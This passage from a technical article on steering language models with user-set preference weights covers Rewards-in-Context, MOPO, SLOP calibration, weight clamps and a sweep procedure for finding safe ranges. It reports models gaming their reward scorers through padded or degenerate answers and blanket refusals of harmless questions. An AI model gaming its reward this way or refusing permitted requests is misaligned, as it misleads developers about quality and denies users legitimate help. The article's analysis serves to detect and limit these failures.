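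Single-objective experts also did best at the corners in other experiments. In Wang and colleagues' tests with three rewards, they beat both the parameter-conditioned policy and the prompt-based policy at all three corners, while the full version of Conditional Language Policy did better than merging at interior weights. Gupta and colleagues found that experts trained separately with online DPO scored highest on their own objectives but poorly on the one they had not trained on. MO-ODPO's shared training reduced that problem.

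A shared model therefore seems to be milder at the corners than a dedicated expert. This could be an advantage if some of the expert's extra reward comes from exploiting its scorer, but reward scores alone can't show whether it does. Wang and colleagues avoided a true corner in one experiment to limit reward hacking. When they studied a single reward at different KL penalties, they gave the factuality scorer a weight of 0.9 and a measure of overlap with a human-written summary a weight of 0.1.

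Even well inside the training range, the same weights can produce different behavior depending on how the model was trained. Gupta and colleagues asked three models how to get a bank job with a fake identity, with weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. MO-ODPO listed the risks and advised against it. A policy that used the same prompt format but was trained by reinforcement learning gave advice on a fake résumé. Rewards-in-Context also gave such advice but warned of the possible consequences.

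### Requesting reward values instead of weights

SteerLM (2023) and Rewards-in-Context (2024) put reward values in the prompt. A developer scores existing responses, writes each response's scores before its prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the response, so the model learns what text with those scores looks like. To get a very helpful answer, the user requests a high helpfulness score. Rewards-in-Context also uses a function to convert preference weights into target scores, and it repeats the fine-tuning on the model's own high-scoring responses.

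As Lee and colleagues point out, both methods require the range of each reward to be known in advance. If the highest helpfulness score in the data is 4, no training examples match a request for 6. The model might treat the 6 as a 4 or respond in some other way, since the training objective doesn't favour either outcome.

A combination of scores can be missing from the training data even when each score is common. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict strongly on HH-RLHF. If their scores are jointly normal, fewer than one response in 10,000 is in the top tenth on both, compared with one in 100 if the scores were unrelated. A dataset of 161,000 examples would then contain only about a dozen "very helpful and very harmless" responses for the model to learn from. A conversion function can avoid such requests by producing only combinations that the data contains, but a user who enters target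 scores directly can still request the missing ones.

Requests at the top of the observed range have a different weakness, because the scorer overrates a disproportionate number of the highest-scoring responses. If true quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of a response's advantage over the average score is, on average, error. Imitating the highest-scoring responses copies those errors, although it doesn't search for new ones as reinforcement learning does.

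In Gupta and colleagues' summarization experiments, Rewards-in-Context responded to its inputs early, producing a well-spread front after the first epoch, but improved little afterwards. MO-ODPO began with a narrow front and widened it. Rewards-in-Context also did much worse when Lee and colleagues re-scored its answers with unfamiliar reward models.

Directional Preference Alignment, another 2024 method, requires the user to express preferences as a direction, meaning a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. The user can therefore change the balance between preferences but not their overall strength. For example, a request in the direction of (5, −4) becomes about (0.78, −0.62), which keeps the same ratio. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) groups the method with Rewards-in-Context because both add reward scores to the input during supervised fine-tuning.

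The fixed length still allows negative values, so a designer has to limit the angle to exclude them. With two objectives, angles from 0° to 90° keep both values non-negative, and a narrower range such as 10° to 80° would also exclude the corners. Training can then cover every direction the interface accepts.

### Weights below zero or above 100%

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested their method, MOC, on what they call unseen preferences. They trained one model on eleven weight settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, then tested it on four random settings not used in training. Performance showed no obvious drop. But the new weights were all non-negative and summed to 1, and training had included both corners, so the test measures interpolation, as He and colleagues say.

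Within that range, the balance between MOC's two rewards changed in the requested order across all eleven settings, for both humor with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. For Rewards-in-Context, about six of the 55 pairs of settings were in the wrong order on humor and helpfulness.

MOC also uses the weights as targets for the rewards, which is unusual. Besides maximizing the weighted reward, it penalizes the distance between the model's average rewards and the weights. At (1, 0), it therefore pulls the second reward towards 0, whereas maximizing the weighted reward alone would leave that reward unconstrained. By the same logic, (2, −1) would set a definite target of average rewards of 2 and −1, but the model has never been trained to reach it.

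Lee et al. and Gupta et al. also tested only weights from 0 to 1, so their results don't show how a prompt-based policy responds to "150% helpful, −50% harmless". The policy might treat 150% as strong emphasis, or ignore the minus sign and become more harmless than the user asked.

Lee and colleagues show that if a policy ignores the weights, its optimum is the one for the average training weights. With symmetric sampling, both weights average 0.5, so a request for (5, −4) gets the answer for (0.5, 0.5). The text should be fluent and moderate, and the user may not notice that the setting had no effect. Long prompts could make the policy more likely to ignore the weights, since the weights are then a smaller part of the input.

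The same request has a very different effect on methods that multiply parameters by the preference weights. Conditional Language Policy would take five times the first copy of its layers minus four times the second, and LambdaMix would scale its adapters likewise. Training at ordinary weights doesn't prevent this, because the formula can be computed with any weights. The model may then produce the over-amplified, incoherent text seen with extrapolated merges.

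Trying to make a prompt-based policy respond more strongly to its weights can bring back some of that risk at the corners. Lee and colleagues reason that a policy that partly ignores its weights gets too little steering on each objective, and suggest dividing β by the number of objectives. With two objectives, they lowered β from 0.2 to 0.1 and also raised the limit on KL divergence. The fronts improved, though the higher limit may account for some of the gain. When the policy correctly follows weights of (1, 0), the lower β raises the favoured reward's coefficient from 5 to 10, doubling the effect of any error in that reward.

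## Detecting degenerate output and limiting the range of weights

A developer who lets users set preference weights has to decide what range to allow. The training rewards are a poor guide because a response that exploits a reward model scores higher, just as a better response would.

Fronts and hypervolumes, the usual summaries of steerable models, have the same weakness because researchers mostly compute them from the rewards they trained on. In the router example, the bloated answer scores (0.9, 0.2), so it extends the front beyond the sound answer at (0.7, 0.7) and raises the hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), from 0.49 to 0.53. On a plot, the model that pads its answers would therefore look more steerable. If the scorer had rated the bloated answer's helpfulness at 0.65, that answer would lie inside the front and add nothing to the hypervolume.

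### Scoring the same text again

Lee and colleagues checked for this by taking the responses that each method had already generated for harmlessness and helpfulness and re-scoring them with reward models that no method had trained on. The responses stayed the same, so any change in the ranking had to come from the change of reward models.

MAESTRO kept the outermost front on both datasets. The Rewards-in-Context front collapsed to well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to Rewards-in-Context learning to reproduce particular score values, which ties it closely to the scorers that produced them. The result is a little surprising, because reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring text and might be expected to exploit its scorers more.

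The result needs some caution because part of the gap existed before the re-scoring. Rewards-in-Context already had the smallest hypervolume of the five methods on BeaverTails, at 6.60 against 7.72 for the next lowest. Lee and colleagues also show the re-scored fronts only as plots.

They treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because refusing its mostly harmful prompts is correct, while the HH-RLHF results include the yogurt refusals. BeaverTails is therefore a sensible choice for ranking methods, but a developer needs harmless prompts to find degenerate refusals.

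A model can also give meaningless answers even when its front is smooth and evenly spaced. Luo and colleagues give the example of a request for a story about nuclear physics, with weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on humor. Two models gave responses that weren't funny. One, trained by reinforcement learning on the weighted reward, kept repeating that it was no expert and wasn't sure it should answer. The other, trained with Rewards-in-Context, offered to talk about the Big Bang.

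The humor scorer may explain this, since Lee and colleagues, who used the same classifier, note that it favours brief, casual replies over long expository ones. But this is one prompt, and Luo and colleagues don't give the scores of the two responses, so we can't tell how often such exploitation happens. Because 0.7 is an ordinary weight, the example does show that testing only the corners isn't enough.

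### A test procedure

No single measure catches all of these failures, so a developer needs several at every setting. The sweep should use small steps, perhaps 0.05, and continue past both ends of the range that users will get. If the text degenerates at 1.05, a limit of 1 leaves little margin. Testing beyond the range works best for systems that multiply parameters or token scores by the weight. A policy that reads its weights from the prompt may ignore an out-of-range request, so a fluent answer would be weak evidence about the margin.

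Each prompt needs several responses, sampled with the settings that users will get. If 5% of the responses to a prompt are broken, a single sample misses the problem 95% of the time and ten samples miss it 60% of the time. If n independent responses contain no failures, the model's overall failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.3% for 1,000 responses. Responses to the same prompt aren't independent, so extra prompts improve this estimate more than extra samples do. The length limit should also match real use, because a low limit hides padding.

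| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Scores that hardly move with the weight | Reward hacking |
| Unseen reward model | Errors specific to the training scorer | Errors that both scorers share, such as a bias towards long answers |
| Response length | Bloat and uselessly short answers | Empty or wrong answers of ordinary length |
| Phrases repeated, or copied from the prompt | Loops and copying | The same needless goodbye in thousands of separate answers |
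| Format errors, non-words and unfinished answers | Incoherent text | Fluent padding |
| Refusals of harmless questions | Blanket refusal | Evasive answers that never quite refuse |
| Capability benchmark | Lost knowledge or skill | Incoherent long answers, if the questions are multiple-choice |

It also helps to score how well a response meets the original request, separately from the objectives being steered. Luo and colleagues did this with GPT-4o as the judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, a decoding method called OPAD raised the average score for following the requested preferences from 3.36 to 4.03 out of 5, but lowered the score for meeting the original request from 4.08 to 3.58. Their own method, MATO, raised the preference score by about as much without lowering the score for the original request.

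Results for each prompt matter as much as averages. A refusal rate of 2% could mean that the model occasionally refuses every question, or that it always refuses one question in fifty. Similarly, Lee and colleagues warn that a small gap between a method's best-served and worst-served weights could mean that the method serves every weight well, or that it ignores the weights.

### Reading off a usable range

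Suppose a developer runs such a sweep on a model that balances helpfulness, with weight w, against harmlessness. The numbers in this table are invented. Both scorers rate helpfulness on the same scale, and "broken" covers loops, non-words and unfinished answers.

| w | Training scorer | Unseen scorer | Median length (tokens) | Broken | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 40 | 3.0% | 71% |
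| 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 70 | 0.5% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 120 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 170 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 210 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 260 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 340 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 520 | 0.9% | 1% |
| 1.25 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 900 | 6.0% | 1% |

Before looking at the results, the developer decided to accept at most 5% refusals of harmless questions and 1% broken text, and required that the held-out helpfulness score not fall as the weight on helpfulness rises. The refusal limit rules out weights of 0.1 and below. At w = 1 the text is still mostly intact, but the held-out score has dropped and the median length has jumped, which suggests padding. The usable range is therefore about 0.25 to 0.9. With the training scorer alone, the developer would have chosen 1.25.

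A finer sweep between 0.1 and 0.25, and between 0.9 and 1, would locate the limits more precisely. The developer should then confirm them on new prompts, because choosing a range on one set of prompts favours settings that happened to do well on it. The range applies only to this model and these generation settings. In the experiments with code models, for example, the stable range of merging coefficients changed with the task and the size of the model, and training a linearized model seemed to widen it.

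### Clamps and minimum weights

The simplest remedy is a clamp, which replaces any request outside the usable range with the nearest allowed weight. With a range of 0.25 to 0.9, a request for 1 gets 0.9, and moving the slider beyond either limit has no further effect. The interface can avoid this by stretching the usable range over the whole slider, so that the top position sets the weight to 0.9, but this changes what the numbers on the slider mean.

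Clamping takes very little computation, but it has to limit the quantity that degrades the output, which may not be the preference weight. Bone Soups trains its experts on mixed rewards, and at a mixing level of 0.7, a preference weight of 0.9 already requires a merging coefficient of 1.5. A clamp that keeps preference weights between 0 and 1 would still allow that coefficient.

With several objectives, a developer can guarantee each one a minimum weight m by replacing every requested weight w with

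m + (1 − nm)·w

where n is the number of objectives. For three objectives and a minimum of 0.1, a request for (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The cost grows with n. With ten objectives and the same minimum, every request turns into equal weights and the user has no control left.

How large the minimum must be depends on the exploit. Suppose a bad answer gains g on the favoured objective and loses l on the other. It stops beating the good answer when

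m > g/(g + l)

For the bloated answer in the router example, this minimum is the switching point found earlier, a weight of about 0.29 on concision. A minimum of 0.1 stops only exploits that lose more than nine times as much as they gain. That may still be enough for some failures. In the Malawi news summary, mixing in 10% of the completeness expert restored some of the missing content. But a minimum as low as 0.01 is too small to matter.

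### Lower bounds on the results

A minimum weight constrains the reward, but developers usually care about the model's output. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain et al., 2025) proposes MOPO, which maximizes one primary objective, minus a KL penalty, while requiring each of the other objectives to reach a threshold. MOPO learns from pairs of ranked responses, so it measures an objective by the probability that a response would win a comparison on it.

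For a primary objective with win probability P₁ and one secondary objective with win probability P₂, the solution has a familiar form:

p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp((P₁ + c·P₂)/β)

The number c acts as a weight on the secondary objective. Training automatically raises c when the secondary objective is below its threshold and lowers it when the objective is above. If the model meets the threshold without this weight, c is zero and the result is an ordinary corner optimum, so a threshold that is too low gives no protection.

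The threshold also applies to an average. In the router example, suppose average concision must be at least 0.5 and there is no KL penalty. The sound answer scores 0.7 on concision and the bloated one 0.2, so the best policy meets the requirement exactly while giving the bloated answer 40% of the time. This is another reason to look at results for each prompt.

MOPO estimates win probabilities from a limited dataset, so a model could appear to meet a threshold by luck. To guard against this, MOPO reweights the data, within a set KL distance, to make the estimated win probability for each secondary objective as low as possible, and applies the threshold to that estimate.

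Agnihotri and colleagues compared MOPO with models trained on a single reward, using Zephyr-7B and 2,000 test prompts. These are the normalized scores:

| Training | Helpfulness | Humor | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humor only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Each single-objective model scores negative on the other two objectives. MOPO scores positive on all three, but its score on each is roughly half of the best. These scores come from reward models, so they don't show whether MOPO's text is free of exploits.

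Choosing the thresholds is difficult because nobody knows in advance which values are achievable. MOPO periodically resets each threshold to a fraction of what the current model achieves, and replaces the reference model with a recent version of the trained one. Agnihotri and colleagues report that this made training more stable. The resets also allow the thresholds to fall over time. If the fraction is 0.9, a model that drops to its threshold after every reset could lose 65% of its starting level in ten resets.

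The largest drawback for a steerable system is that the thresholds apply during training. Agnihotri and colleagues traced their front by varying the threshold, so a user can't move along it with a slider after training. They consider this acceptable because users rarely state explicit weights and it is unclear what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" should mean.

### Fixing the strength

A check that the weights sum to one accepts (5, −4), so a developer can instead require the squared weights to sum to one, as Directional Preference Alignment does. This also makes the strength vary less across ordinary settings. With ten objectives, equal weights become about 0.32 each instead of 0.1, so putting all the weight on one objective multiplies its coefficient by about 3.2 instead of ten.

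A more direct approach is to adjust β at each setting until the KL divergence from the reference model is the same for all of them. This controls how far the output moves, but the developer has to measure the divergence at every setting.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In the sweep from (1, 0) to (5, −4) by Shi and colleagues, direction and strength changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage a fixed strength would have prevented. A limit on strength also doesn't restore an objective with zero weight. The needless goodbyes in Meta's chatbot, for example, required so little divergence that any practical limit would allow them.

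### Calibrating the weights on trusted answers

A developer can tune the weights against a small set of answers known to be right or wrong, instead of restricting them in advance. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) does this for a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), which multiplies the probabilities of several models together, each raised to its own power. The pool can also include reward models, using exp(r) in place of a probability, where r is the reward. The powers, called pooling weights, can be any real numbers, including negative ones.

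The method samples candidate answers from one model, scores them with every member of the pool, and uses the weighted scores to pick one. It calibrates the weights on about 200 trusted questions, adjusting them to make correct picks more likely. The best weights are sometimes infinite, so the method includes an optional penalty on their squared size.

Wang and colleagues paired a model that answers questions about images with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. The answering model alone was right 63.4% of the time. Calibration relied almost entirely on the reward model when it was accurate, and shifted towards the answering model as the reward model got worse. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of random guessing, the best weight on the reward model became negative, because the answer it scored highest was now reliably a wrong one. When Wang and colleagues allowed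 only non-negative weights, the system fell back to its baseline and lost the benefit of the negative weight.

They also pooled four small language models on grade-school maths. The table gives average accuracy for two choices of the model that supplies the candidates. "Equal" gives every model a pooling weight of 1, and "best single rule" picks the top candidate using whichever uncalibrated score worked best.

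| Candidates from | No selection | Equal | Best single rule | Calibrated, top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Calibration helped the weak model a lot, but it added nothing over simpler rules for the strongest one. The weak model's weights ranged from −9.4 to 35. These weights multiply the average log-probability per token, so they are less extreme than they look. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 35 is equivalent to a weight of 0.35 on the log-probability of the whole answer.

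The method needs trusted answers and many candidates, up to 200 per question in the maths test. Wang and colleagues tested it only where answers are clearly right or wrong, and they list safety objectives as future work. Calibration also can't determine how much a user values brevity. In a steerable system, calibration would be more useful for setting the overall strength, or for deciding how much to trust each of several scorers of the same objective.

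### Infinite weights on a finite pool

*From Constitutions to Control* tests rewards that combine many criteria. It turns Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and uses 89 of them in its experiments. A language model scores candidate responses on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. For every training prompt, the candidate with the highest reward in a fixed pool becomes an example for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

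The study also allows an infinite coefficient, which ranks one criterion above all the others. In the closed-form optimum, an infinite weight would put all the probability on whichever possible responses score highest, however strange they are. A finite pool prevents this, because the chance of selecting a given response from N independent samples is at most N times its original probability. With 16 candidates, a nonsense answer with an original probability of one in a million has at most a 16 in a million chance of being selected, even at infinite weight.

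This protection depends on the bad text being rare. If 5% of a model's answers are padded and the scorer always ranks padding first, a pool of 16 will select a padded answer 56% of the time. Fine-tuning on the selected answers then makes padding more common, and another round of selection would start from the worse model. With 16 candidates per round, a second round raises the limit from 16 times the original probability to 256 times. The limit is also relative to the probabilities in whatever process produced the pool, so a developer who prompts for unusual candidates to get more variety has already made some unusual text common.

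A pool also cannot prevent harm that the scorer measures correctly. In the study, raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the fine-tuned models more helpful but also more harmful. The weights were finite and the prompts and pools stayed the same, so the weights alone determined which examples the models learned from.

### Do limits deny users legitimate extremes?

Some users have good reasons to want extreme weights. A program that reads a model's output may need one-word answers. *From Constitutions to Control* gives the example of professional biologists in a controlled setting who need information that a general assistant should withhold. The SLOP results also provide a technical reason against limiting weights, since a ban on negative weights would have discarded useful information.

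Users want a result, and the most extreme weight may not be the best way to get it. In the invented sweep, the unseen scorer rates answers as more helpful at w = 0.9 than at w = 1, so a user who wants maximum helpfulness loses nothing from a clamp at 0.9. Someone who needs one-word answers can ask for them in the prompt, or the developer can set a length limit. The negative weights in SLOP came from calibration on trusted answers and serve to correct a faulty scorer, not to express a user's preferences. A developer can calibrate weights in the same way behind the interface while still limiting what users may request.

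The reply fails when a developer sets the limits by habit. Full weight on helpfulness gave a fluent, relevant answer to the hunting question, and a clamp that ruled it out without evidence of harm would restrict the user for no benefit. Developers can avoid this by basing the limits on a sweep, and can widen them for users who have tested a setting on their own task. Whether to allow the biologists' request is a separate question, because the text they want may be coherent. The decision depends on who is asking and what they could do with the answer, and a limit on weights is a crude way to make it.
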